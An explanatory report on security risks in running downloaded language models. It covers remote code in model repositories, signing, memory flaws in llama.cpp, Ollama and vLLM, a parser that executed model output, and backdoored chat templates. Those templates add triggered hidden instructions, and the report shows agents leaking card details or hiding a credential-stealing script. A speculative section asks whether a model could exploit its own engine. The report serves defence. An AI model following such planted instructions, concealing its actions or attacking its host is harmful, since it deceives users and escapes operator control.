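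Some models need extra code to work. Developers who invent a new architecture often publish it before Hugging Face's software library supports it, so they include Python files with instructions for using the weights. The library runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The files then run with the user's permissions and can do anything the user's other programs can.

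In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), Siddiq, Romel and colleagues searched five platforms for such code. They found it in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2,107,935 model repositories, or 1.74%. Most of these models (64.4%) generate text. The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.2%) and ModelScope (4.65%). All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub included custom code. PyTorch Hub's loading function downloads a repository and runs its code, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

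Well-known developers use the option too. Siddiq and colleagues give an example for DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek's official account. A user who has turned the option on for several models from reputable developers may do the same for a copy uploaded by a stranger without much thought.

Siddiq and colleagues also searched the code for security problems, but the results are a poor measure of how many repositories are malicious. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, mostly for a minor programming habit. Another, which looks for known malware patterns, flagged 7%, but more than four-fifths of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. The researchers didn't regard these matches as clear evidence of malware.

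None of the five platforms fully isolates custom code when a model loads. Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 developer discussions and found that many people misunderstood the option. Some thought it only let the library read a model's description, and others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model.

A similar feature helped an intruder break into Hugging Face in July 2026. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, partly through a loader that accepted code from the dataset's repository. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models.

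### Account names and pinned revisions

Checking the account name would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. The safest way to find the right account is to follow a link from the maker's website. A link from the model page to the maker's material doesn't prove that the page is genuine, since the fake page also linked to OpenAI's PDF. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes earlier uses of similar names, in which uploaders registered organisation names on Hugging Face that resembled or exactly matched those of known companies.

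Hugging Face gives some organisations a badge to show that it has verified their identity. As Siddiq and colleagues point out, the badge doesn't mean anyone has checked the organisation's models for security problems. Files on an official account were uploaded by someone with access to it, but that person could have used a stolen password.

Pinning a revision protects a user against later changes to a repository. A revision is a saved state of the repository with its own identifier, and a user who pins one always requests that state instead of the latest. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this as a defence against reused names. If a hospital had pinned a revision of toothfAIry before the sale of DentalAI, the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that revision, so the download would fail.

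Pinning a revision doesn't show that it is safe. A user who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malicious loader every time. Pinning also doesn't control what the files download when they run. The loader took its command from an outside site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository.

For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest scanning a model and then keeping a copy in storage that the organisation controls. Later changes on the hub don't affect this copy, but it still contains any malicious code that the scan missed.

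### A matching hash from the wrong publisher

A hash shows whether two files are the same, but not who made them. Suppose the fake Privacy Filter's page had listed a hash for loader.py. It is a SHA-256 hash, a common type written as 64 characters, and begins with 6db01158. A user who downloads the file and calculates its hash gets the same 64 characters.

If the download's SHA-256 hash matches the one on the page, the user can be confident of having the exact file that the page describes, undamaged and unaltered, because there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The match doesn't show that OpenAI had anything to do with the file, because the attacker wrote the file, calculated its hash and put both on the page.

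6db01158 is the start of the real hash that HiddenLayer published for the malicious loader. If the same user had compared the file's hash with HiddenLayer's list, the match would have shown that the file was malware. The calculation is identical in both cases, but the meaning of a match depends on who supplied the hash.

A hash published on OpenAI's own website would be much more useful, but it could verify only the files it covers, not a stranger's quantised copy. An attacker could also put a malicious loader next to a copy of OpenAI's genuine weights, and the weights would still pass the check. A downloaded script cannot be trusted to check itself either, as the false checksum function in the fake repository's loader shows.

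### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The signer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Sentry* (2025) explains that the signing software Sigstore reduces the content to a short hash and then signs the hash. If anyone later changes the file, its hash no longer matches the signed one.

A model usually consists of several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends listing every file with its hash and signing the list. The user's software checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. This exposes changes to settings files as well as weights. It exposes an added file, such as a malicious loader, only if the software also rejects files that aren't on the list.

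Secret keys can leak, and many developers don't want to manage them. As Google (2025) explains, Sigstore lets developers sign with an identity they already use to log in. It also records signatures in a public log, where others can look for signatures on malicious files.

The user still has to know whose signature to expect. The attacker behind Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter, and that signature would have been mathematically valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the user to enter the expected identity, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes matching the signature to "a known, trusted identity". If the user copies that identity from the attacker's page, the check has the same weakness as the hash in the example.

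A signature, used properly, can protect a user even when someone breaks into the hub. If the July intruder had altered a signed model, the maker's signature would have exposed the change. A hash shown only on the hub would have been less reliable, because the intruder might have replaced it too.

A valid signature shows that the holder of an identity approved these exact files, but not that the model is safe. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the computers used for training, and a known maker could sign a model that it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. HiddenLayer, a security vendor that helped develop the signing standard, treats signing as an addition to scanning, not a replacement for it. It has an interest in that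 advice, but the reasoning is sound.

### Records of training and conversion

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the model was made. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore proposes signed statements that a model came from particular inputs through a particular process. For example, a quantiser could state which revision of Google's Gemma a GGUF file came from and which program converted it. The user could check the quantiser's signature on that statement and, if Google had signed the original model, Google's signature too.

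Such a record shows who vouches for each step, but that person could be lying. A dishonest quantiser could name the genuine Gemma as the source and still alter the weights. The Coalition responds that users can stop trusting anyone whose claims turn out to be false, but this helps only after somebody discovers the lie.

A user with enough disk space and memory can avoid relying on the quantiser by downloading the maker's weights and quantising them at home. Repeating the original training to check the maker's claims is far harder, since it takes enormous computing power and all of the training data.

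Records of a model's ancestry are also useful after a problem is discovered. Nguyen and colleagues used the tags that name a model's parent to find 419 models fine-tuned from ones that a security company had flagged. But uploaders fill in these tags themselves, so the method will miss some descendants.

### Adoption of model signing

Tools for signing models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a free signing program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, in April 2025. The program works with models of any format or size.

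The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed every one of its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to sign models at scale. NVIDIA says it signs each version of a model as part of publishing it.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes signing as already integrated into Google's Kaggle, another large hub, while HiddenLayer describes Kaggle as still adopting the standard.

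Users of Hugging Face, where most of the fakes described here appeared, still rely mainly on protections other than makers' signatures. Siddiq and colleagues compared the hubs' defences as of October 2025. For Hugging Face, they list scanning, warnings, identity badges and support for safetensors, but no signature check.

Signed records of how a model was made are less developed than signatures on its files. In September 2025 the OpenSSF program could sign a model's files, but it planned to add signed statements about their origin in a later release. Signatures protect only users who check them, and Nguyen and colleagues saw no sign of such checks in the recurring patterns they studied.

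## Flaws in llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM that a model file or a model's output can trigger

Loading a GGUF or safetensors file doesn't run code from the file, so an attacker who uses one has to exploit a bug in the inference engine. Researchers have found many such bugs in llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. Most involve a malformed file or a malicious request to a server, but one in vLLM could be triggered by text the model generated.

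### How a false number corrupts memory

When an engine loads a model, it reserves blocks of memory and copies the weights into them. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which let a program read or write past the end of a block without warning. Reading too far returns whatever the program keeps next to the block, perhaps a password or part of another conversation, while writing too far overwrites that data. Overwriting often crashes the program, but if the overwritten data includes the address of a function the program is about to call, an attacker can choose what runs next.

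The model file gives the dimensions of each tensor, or block of weights, such as 4,096 by 4,096, and the engine multiplies them to work out how much memory it needs. Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of digits, so a result that is too large loses its leading digits. With three digits, 1,004 would be stored as 4. An engine that relies on the shortened result reserves room for 4 items and then handles the block as if it held 1,004.

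*Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), a llama.cpp advisory from March, describes a flaw that a model file can trigger. Certain dimensions in a GGUF file made the engine calculate a size of 4 megabytes for a tensor that would need exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the false size got past the engine's memory checks. An attacker only has to get someone to load the file, which corrupts memory and might let the attacker run code. The advisory lists builds before b7437 as affected but gives b7824 as the patched build, so it is safest to treat anything older than b7824 as vulnerable.

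The same part of llama.cpp has had similar problems before and since. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-53630* records an earlier, since-fixed overflow in the function that reads GGUF files. A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability. On 15 May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several more flaws, including one in how llama.cpp handles a file's alignment value. Blocks of data in the file start at multiples of this value. llama.cpp checked that it was a power of two but set no upper limit, and a very large value overflows the calculation that uses it. The reporter rated this flaw critical, but it did not yet have a CVE number.

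Getting from corrupted memory to running code can take a lot of extra work. In *Lethal Language Models*, Gerste (2025), who works for the code-checking tool company Sonar, describes doing this in Ollama 0.6.8. Ollama read a list of positions from the model file and set the bit at each position in a table to 1, without checking that the table was long enough. A malicious file could therefore change single bits elsewhere in memory from 0 to 1, but not from 1 to 0. Gerste used this to fill an empty slot where the program looked for a function's address, and eventually made Ollama run the text of a prompt as a system command.

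The official release of Ollama prevented this by loading its code at a random place in memory each time it ran, so an attacker couldn't know which address to write. Gerste demonstrated the attack on a copy of Ollama built without this protection.

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama builds on llama.cpp but has its own code for reading GGUF files. Before version 0.17.1, a flaw in that code (CVE-2026-7482) could leak the server's memory. A GGUF file could declare a tensor larger than the whole file. When Ollama converted such a file to a different precision, it read past the end of the data and copied neighbouring memory into the new model. That memory could contain prompts, messages and access keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*.

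The attacker uploads a hostile model file, has the server convert it, and then has the server send the finished model to a site the attacker controls. Cyera, which found the flaw, says in its advisory *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that this takes three requests and no password. The victim never chooses or downloads the file. Someone who runs Ollama on a laptop that accepts no connections from other machines isn't exposed to this attack, even if they download models from untrusted sources.

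Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The Hacker News reported in *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) that the flaw likely affects more than 300,000 servers, but Cyera's figure counts exposed servers, and some of their owners had probably updated. Ollama released the fixed version on 25 February, almost ten weeks before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May (NewMaxx, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, 2026).

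llama.cpp's own loader didn't have this flaw. Suiche (2026), in *Bleeding Llama*, explains that it keeps count of the bytes left in the file and refuses to read more than that. Ollama's developers lost this check when they rewrote the loader in another language, Go. An AI agent wrote that explanation for the site of the security researcher Matt Suiche, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the official description of the flaw.

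### Cyera's ten flaws in llama.cpp

On 7 August 2026 Cyera published an audit of llama.cpp that found ten flaws. The researchers looked at three places where outside data reaches code that manages memory manually: the settings in a GGUF file, requests to the bundled web server (llama-server), and calls from Android apps. The table covers nine of them.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Effect | Patch status |
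|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-70639 | A model file that an Android app opens | The app crashes | Vulnerable code removed in build b7446 |
| CVE-2026-43622 | The activity of an Android app | Crash, possibly code execution | Vulnerable code removed in build b7446 |
| CVE-2026-70640 | The inputs and timing of an Android app | Code execution inside the app | Partly fixed |
| CVE-2026-43628 | One setting in a request to llama-server | Crash or distorted output | Affects builds up to b9058 |
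| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Requests to llama-server as it goes to sleep | Crash, possibly code execution | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43629 | Files in llama-server's folder of saved states | Corrupted memory, possibly code execution | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-43630 | Files in llama-server's folder of saved states | Memory leaks into the server's logs | Fixed in build b8487 |
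| CVE-2026-43627 | Numbers that another program passes to llama.cpp | A memory block that is too small | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |

Only one of these nine flaws starts with a malformed model file, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2026-70639* (2026) that this flaw crashes the app. Confirming who made the model doesn't protect the user from the other eight.

The two sleep flaws have the same cause. llama-server has an option to unload the model after a period without requests, which frees memory for other programs. If a long request arrives just before that happens, the server can confirm that it is awake and start reading the request while another part of the program unloads the model. The code reading the request then looks up the model's vocabulary at its old memory address. If the attacker has sent enough other requests, the attacker's data may now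 be stored there. This kind of mistake is called a use-after-free.

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026) describes the result as remote code execution, but Cyera's researchers did not manage to run code. About once in 100 attempts, they replaced the freed memory with their own data and made the server read from an address based on it. To run code, they would also have needed to find out where the program's code was in memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the attacker has only a short time to act, and the server is vulnerable only if its owner has turned on the sleep option. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the flaw as of 7 August.

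The build numbers in VulnCheck's record end at b9060 because that was the latest build at the time, but Cyera found the flaw still present in b9445 on 1 June. The Linux distribution Debian lists the status of its own llama.cpp package as "undetermined" in *CVE-2026-43631*.

Cyera did achieve code execution on Android. Many apps had copied sample code from llama.cpp that contained a memory flaw. If the user left a chat while the model was busy, one part of the app could free memory that another part was still using. An attacker who could feed text to the app could then fill the freed memory and take control of the app. The attacker's code would have the app's permissions, which might be enough to read its private files or saved passwords but not to control the whole phone. llama.cpp replaced the sample in December 2025, but apps that copied the old version keep the flaw until their developers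 replace it too. Cyera considers the new version only partly safe.

A flaw's severity score may not reflect how much access an attacker needs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) rates the saved-state flaw 9.2 out of 10, even though the attacker must already be able to write files to a folder on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43628* (2026) gives a lower score, 8.5, to a flaw that lets an attacker crash the server for everyone using it by putting one extreme number in an otherwise ordinary chat request.

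An attacker can also gain more by combining flaws. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*, the saved-state leak can reveal memory addresses, the kind of information Cyera lacked when it attacked the sleeping server.

### The disputed reports and the narrower security policy

Cyera says it tried for about a year to get these flaws fixed and assigned CVE numbers. It reported the first, CVE-2026-43627, to the maintainers of llama.cpp on 13 July 2025, and they closed the report on 5 January 2026 without a fix. Two days later Cyera submitted its Android reports. The maintainers closed them the same day, having already rewritten that code. Cyera reported the sleep flaws around April, and the maintainers closed that report around May, again without a fix.

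Cyera had also asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for CVE numbers in October 2025. According to Cyera, MITRE acknowledged several requests but never assigned any numbers, and Cyera got them from VulnCheck in May 2026. Five of the ten flaws were still unpatched on 1 June, so Cyera published its own patches for them. All of this is Cyera's account of the dispute, and as a vendor it benefits from publicity about the flaws it finds.

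On 11 January 2026, llama.cpp merged a revision by ngxson that narrowed what the project accepts as a vulnerability. The policy now covers the core library, the code that handles GGUF files and most of llama-server. It excludes the server's web interface, its experimental features, features that the project advises against using in untrusted environments, and bugs that only let an attacker crash or overload the server. People can still report excluded problems as ordinary bugs. Vulnerability reports must include a working demonstration, and the project rejects reports written entirely by AI.

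The maintainers closed the first reports several days before the new policy took effect, so it can't explain those closures. The policy may have affected the report on the sleep flaws. It lists llama-server as covered code, but it also advises users not to expose the server to an untrusted network, and it doesn't count issues covered by that advice as vulnerabilities. A maintainer could therefore reasonably treat the sleep flaws as either covered or excluded. Cyera doesn't say why the maintainers closed that report.

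ngxson's revision came without a stated reason for the narrower scope. The policy offers some clues. Volunteers maintain the project on what it calls a "reasonable-effort basis", and it asks collaborators to help review private reports. Together with the rules on demonstrations and AI, this suggests that the volunteers were receiving more poor reports than they could handle.

llama.cpp sometimes fixes problems that it tells users to avoid. One feature lets several machines share the work of running a model, and the policy warns against using it on an untrusted network. GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a flaw in that feature that let anyone who could connect to it run code on the machine, without a password or a model file. llama.cpp patched the flaw in build b8492.

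### Testing four engines with malformed files

In *LIMA*, Sen, Longoria and Liu collected 60 published vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, another program for running models locally, and reproduced 58 of them in isolated containers. In 25 of the 60 (42%), the attack came through the model file or the process of fetching it, before anyone typed a prompt. The researchers call this group LIMA, for Local Inference framework-Model Attack surface.

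Twelve of the 25 flaws were in llama.cpp or software built around it, 11 in Ollama and two in vLLM. A false number in the file usually corrupted memory in llama.cpp but usually crashed the server in Ollama, because the Go language stops a program that tries to use memory outside a block. Four of the Ollama flaws were instead in the way it fetches models, and let an attacker, for instance, write or delete files elsewhere on the machine.

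Sen and colleagues then built LIMAScan, a tool that uses these patterns to create malformed files and requests and checks for crashes or leaks. They ran 33 tests in about four minutes and found seven new flaws, four of which involved a model file or its settings. They reported all seven to the developers, who had not fixed them when the paper was written.

A 48-byte test file crashed Ollama 0.17.0 by declaring an enormous length for a piece of text. Ollama converted that length to a signed integer, which made it negative, so it passed the check for text that was too long. Ollama then tried to use a block of negative length, and the Go runtime halted the program.

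Another file crashed LocalAI because it declared more than four billion settings, and LocalAI ran out of memory allocating space for them all. The researchers had based the file on a flaw already patched in llama.cpp, but LocalAI used a different parser, written by other people in another language, that lacked the same check.

The most serious new flaw was in LocalAI, which lets users import a short model configuration that can name programs to start as tools. LocalAI didn't check which programs these were, so anyone who could reach the import function could run commands on the server, even without a model file.

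LIMAScan also triggered 13 previously published flaws, and Sen and colleagues concluded that these remained unpatched in recent releases. That is doubtful for the nine in vLLM, because the researchers tested vLLM 0.8.3. Version 0.10.1.1 had come out in August 2025, months before the Ollama version they tested was current.

The 42% figure is a share of the flaws that people have found and published, so it depends on where researchers have looked. It shows that model files are a common way to attack these programs, but it doesn't measure how likely a download is to contain such an attack.

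### A parser that ran the model's output

An engine also processes the model's text after it is generated. In July 2025, vLLM's developers added a parser for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. The model writes every argument of a tool call as text, and the parser has to convert each one to the type the tool expects, such as a number or a list.

If the tool's description gave a type that the parser recognised, the parser converted the text to that type. Otherwise, it passed the text to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. This worked in normal use because eval turns the text of a list into a list, but eval will also run code that deletes a file.

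This flaw, CVE-2025-9141, affected only servers whose owners had turned on tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and only when an argument had a type that the parser didn't recognise. The official advisory (vLLM, 2025) lists versions from 0.10.0 up to, but not including, 0.10.1.1 as affected, and 0.10.1.1 as the fix. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that the project disclosed and patched the flaw on 20 August 2025.

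According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the attacker is a logged-in user who gets the model to pass code as an argument to a tool call. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid login details.

The attack works with a genuine copy of Qwen3-Coder, which only has to follow a request to put certain text into a tool call. The request might also come in a prompt injection, from a web page that the model reads for an honest user. Or a malicious fine-tuner could train the model to produce the text without being asked. In each case, the model must write a tool call that the parser will accept, which instruction tuning trains it to do.

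The code would run on the computer hosting vLLM while the engine was still parsing the tool call, before an agent harness that requires approval for each action could ask the user. By contrast, the harness has a chance to refuse a command sent to a tool that executes commands by design.

### Why tool calls need more parsers

The engine can display plain text as it is, but it has to parse a tool call, sometimes while the model is still generating it. Each new tool-call format usually adds another parser that processes whatever the model produces.

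A parser can also fail without running any code. Two of the vLLM flaws in Sen and colleagues' collection involved search patterns in tool-call parsers. These patterns try many ways of matching the same text, and on certain inputs the time they take grows exponentially and the server stops responding.

Plain text is safer in this respect, but many engines let users require an answer in a fixed structure, such as a form with named fields, which needs its own parser. Sen and colleagues crashed llama-server by sending it a description of such a structure with 50,000 nested brackets. Because the description comes from the user's request, a user can trigger the flaw with any model, base or instruction-tuned.

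A flaw like CVE-2025-9141 can't affect someone who leaves the tool-call parser off, and someone who runs a base model to continue text has no reason to turn it on. If the parser is on, even a model labelled "base" can exploit the flaw if someone has trained it to write text that triggers it.

### Could a model attack its own engine?

If certain text can make an engine run code, a model could in principle write that text on its own initiative. The computer running the model would be a valuable target because it has the hardware to run a large model and a copy of the weights, and in a data centre it may have privileged access to other machines. More flaws of this kind are likely because engines are complex and change quickly, and their developers are under pressure to make them fast. A model that found such a flaw could also save the text that triggers it in a file or at a web address, where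 another model might read and repeat it.

CVE-2025-9141 was a flaw of this kind in vLLM, a widely used engine. vLLM's advisory describes a human attacker, and the CVE isn't evidence that a model has ever exploited such a flaw on its own.

To exploit the engine running it, a model would have to find a usable flaw in that particular engine and version, and an ordinary conversation gives it little information about either. This is less of an obstacle for a coding agent working on the engine's source code. The agent might discover a flaw while doing its job, and it could add one if it has permission to change the code.

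A second objection is that a model may have no motive of its own to attack the engine that runs it. If a model writes malicious text because a web page told it to, the attacker is whoever wrote the page. A model might also have no use for a parser flaw, because many users already give their models tools that can run commands. AI agents can attack computer systems, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed, but that attack was against another organisation's machines, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model would attack its own engine.

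Both objections are weak for an unverified model, because a person can supply the knowledge and the motive. An attacker who knows of a flaw could train a model to write the text that triggers it whenever a chosen condition is met. The model wouldn't need to understand what the text did. But the attack would work only on people using a vulnerable version with the right parser turned on. vLLM fixed CVE-2025-9141 about a month after adding the parser, so a model trained to exploit it would soon have stopped working against people who kept their software up to date.

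The third objection is that large AI companies may run the parser on a different computer from the one that holds the weights, since they often spread a big model over many machines. An attack on the parser would then reach a less valuable machine, and separating the two is a sensible defence for companies that haven't done it. Separation doesn't help most people who run models at home, because the weights, the parser and their personal files are usually on the same computer. Code that exploits the parser can read those files unless the engine runs in a sandbox.

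## Hidden instructions in chat templates

An attacker who alters a model's chat template can use it to run code on the user's computer if the inference engine doesn't restrict what templates can do. Even with restrictions, the template can add instructions to the model's input, and the model will often follow them. A software update can stop the code from running, but it can't stop the added instructions, because chat templates are designed to add text to the model's input.

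### Text that only the model receives

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatML, a widely used layout from OpenAI. Suppose someone sends a local model two messages, "How are you?" and then "It's my birthday today". Like the Gemma template in the weather example, a ChatML template puts markers around "How are you?" and opens a block for the assistant's reply. It also adds a system block above the message to tell the model what it is and what its task is.

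Someone who repackages a model can add a rule to its template. For example, the rule could add "Answer in rhyme" to the system block whenever the latest message contains the word "birthday". If the user writes "How are you?", the model receives exactly what the original template would have produced and replies normally. A message containing "birthday" triggers the rule, and the model replies with a poem.

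The chat window doesn't show what the template adds, so the user can't see the reason for the poem. The engine rebuilds the input for each message, so the rhyming instruction disappears if a third message doesn't mention a birthday. A security filter that checks messages before the engine runs the template will also miss the instruction.

### CVE-2024-34359 and the same mistake in SGLang

A Jinja template can look up the properties of the objects it receives. In Python, those properties include a link to the object's class, and from there a template can reach other parts of the running program, including functions that pass commands to the operating system. Formatting a conversation requires none of this, and Jinja has a restricted mode that blocks such lookups. Programmers call this mode a sandbox too, although it restricts only the template, whereas a container restricts the whole program.

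llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, did not use the restricted mode. In 2024 Patrick Peng discovered that the template in a GGUF file could therefore run any command on the user's machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) gives this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, a severity of 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 fixed it.

The package first tried to match a file's template to a known format. If it found a match, it used its own code; otherwise, it ran the file's template. This gave little protection, because an attacker's template would normally not match.

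The code in OSV's record shows that loading the model only prepares the template, and that the package runs it when the user sends a chat message. Someone who used the package only to continue plain text, as people do with base models, would probably not have triggered the attack. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI* instead describes the attack as happening when the model loads.

JFrog also calls this the only publicly known case in which a GGUF template could run code, but that claim is out of date. In April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates*. The flaw (CVE-2026-5760) was in the code that SGLang, another inference engine, uses for reranking, in which a model sorts documents by how well they match a query. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher Stuart Beck found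 that this code also ran templates without Jinja's restricted mode. If a victim loaded a malicious model, the attacker's code would run when the server received a reranking request.

SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC while CERT/CC was coordinating the disclosure. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated summary, reports that the project merged a fix on 29 April, nine days after the flaw became public, and included it in version 0.5.11. Wiz mentions reports that the flaw had been exploited, but it found no confirmed link to a particular attacker and no entry for the flaw in CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

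JFrog lists Ollama as unaffected by the 2024 flaw. An engine not written in Python has no Python classes for a template to reach, although its template interpreter can have other bugs. Developers of Python engines can repeat the mistake whenever they write new code that runs templates, as happened with SGLang.

### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues studied altered templates that would work even in the restricted mode. Their attacker adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds, then re-uploads the GGUF file. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the top of the system block, ahead of anything the application's developer wrote. Otherwise the template produces the same text as the original. The triggers were ordinary, polite phrases, so a victim could easily set off the attack without further action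 by the attacker.

The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with between one billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. Using the trigger with the original template shows whether the phrase itself changes the answers, and using the altered template without the trigger shows whether the attack stays hidden in normal use.

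In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% of 500 questions correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, accuracy fell to 15%. With only the altered template or only the trigger, accuracy differed from the baseline by less than two percentage points on average.

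The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One Llama model, for instance, named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. A user who didn't already know the correct answers would have had no reason to doubt the wrong ones.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models included the link in 90% of cases when it was visible, 81% when it was in a comment that a web page wouldn't display, and 67% when it had to be encoded. The paper's headline figure of over 80% therefore doesn't apply to encoded links. The smallest Llama model produced the visible link only 39% of the time, and one Llama model never produced the encoded link. No model produced any of the links without both the altered template and the trigger.

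The researchers repeated both tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Triggered accuracy was between 2% and 10% for every combination of model and engine. The rate at which models produced links varied somewhat more, from 54.5% to 67% for one Llama model, but the attack still worked on every engine. Each engine runs the same template and gives the model the same text.

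Fogel (2026) reports in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that the researchers submitted an earlier version of this work to a workshop at ICLR 2026. The current version, prepared for the security conference CCS, also tests agents. Pillar, the company behind the research, benefits from attention to the problem because it sells a product that checks templates. However, the researchers have released their code and results for others to check.

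### Hijacked agents

An agent can act on a hidden instruction directly, without anyone first having to believe a wrong answer. Fogel and colleagues tested this with browser-use, a program that lets a model operate a web browser. They asked a Qwen3 model with an altered template to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger for the hidden instruction was text that appears on any payment form, so the user didn't have to type it.

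In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before it filled in the form, then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, where the task never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. The card details were fake and the server was on the researchers' own machine. The researchers loaded the altered template from a separate file instead of packing it into the GGUF. The model receives the same input either way, but this leaves out a step of the attack they describe.

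Their other demonstration used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, with the model CodeScout-14B. In five trials with the trigger, the agent built a web application that loaded a script from the attacker's server, but didn't mention the script when describing its work. When someone opened the application, the script took a login token for the developer's programming environment. In five trials without the trigger, the researchers found nothing unusual in the generated files.

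Fogel and colleagues also used two standard collections of agent tasks. In AgentDojo, which includes tasks such as handling bank payments, messages and travel bookings, they measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's task. In Agent Security Bench, which gives the agent a set of legitimate tools plus one from the attacker, they measured how often the agent used the attacker's tool.

| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
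|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's task succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B used the attacker's tool in 33.5% of runs with the hidden instruction, but it also did so in 17.2% of runs with the original template and no trigger. The hidden instruction therefore accounts for only about half of the 33.5%.

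The paper reports 3,868 episodes, or runs of a task, for these tests, including control conditions. Only about a quarter of the episodes had both the altered template and the trigger. The results vary too much between models to support the paper's claim that the attack reliably hijacks tool use. The attack usually worked on Mistral-8B but usually failed on Qwen3-8B.

Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low rate to its long reasoning before acting. In about 46% of its failures, the model focused on the user's task and overlooked the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted, and in 15% it miscopied an account number. The researchers argue that the low rate isn't a safety property, since the model rarely refused the instruction. A user is still safer with a model that overlooks the instruction, but an attacker might get the model to follow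 it by rewording it.

The attack also made agents complete fewer of their users' tasks. On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B's completion rate fell from 54% to 34%, and Mistral-8B's fell from 35% to 16%. Some users would notice that something was wrong, even if they didn't suspect the template.

The researchers also tested four defences against prompt injection. These mostly mark or surround outside material, such as e-mails and tool results, so that the model won't treat it as instructions. But an altered template puts its instruction in the system block, where genuine instructions normally go. Three of the defences made little or no difference. The fourth, a more forceful instruction to ignore injected instructions, cut Mistral-8B's rate on Agent Security Bench from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any of its normal tasks.

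Checks on the agent's actions could still work. An agent harness that prompts the user before contacting an unfamiliar website would also do so before sending the card details to one, because it examines the model's output regardless of where the instruction came from.

### BadTemplate and a condition written in English

In Fogel and colleagues' attack, the template program checks for the trigger and adds the instruction only if the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues' attack, BadTemplate, instead adds the same sentence to every conversation. The sentence is an instruction to the model to give a certain answer if the user's text contains the trigger, so the model has to check for the trigger itself. The altered template belongs to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the attack isn't limited to GGUF files.

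Wang and colleagues tested six models with public weights on sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or types of product. They counted the attack as successful when the model put a text containing the trigger in the attacker's category. With a one-word trigger, the success rate for film reviews was 99.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and 100% for Mistral-Small, but 47% for Phi-3.5. Each test had equal numbers of texts in every category, so a model that ignored the hidden instruction and sorted every film review correctly would still score 50%. Phi-3.5's score is therefore not evidence that the attack worked on it.

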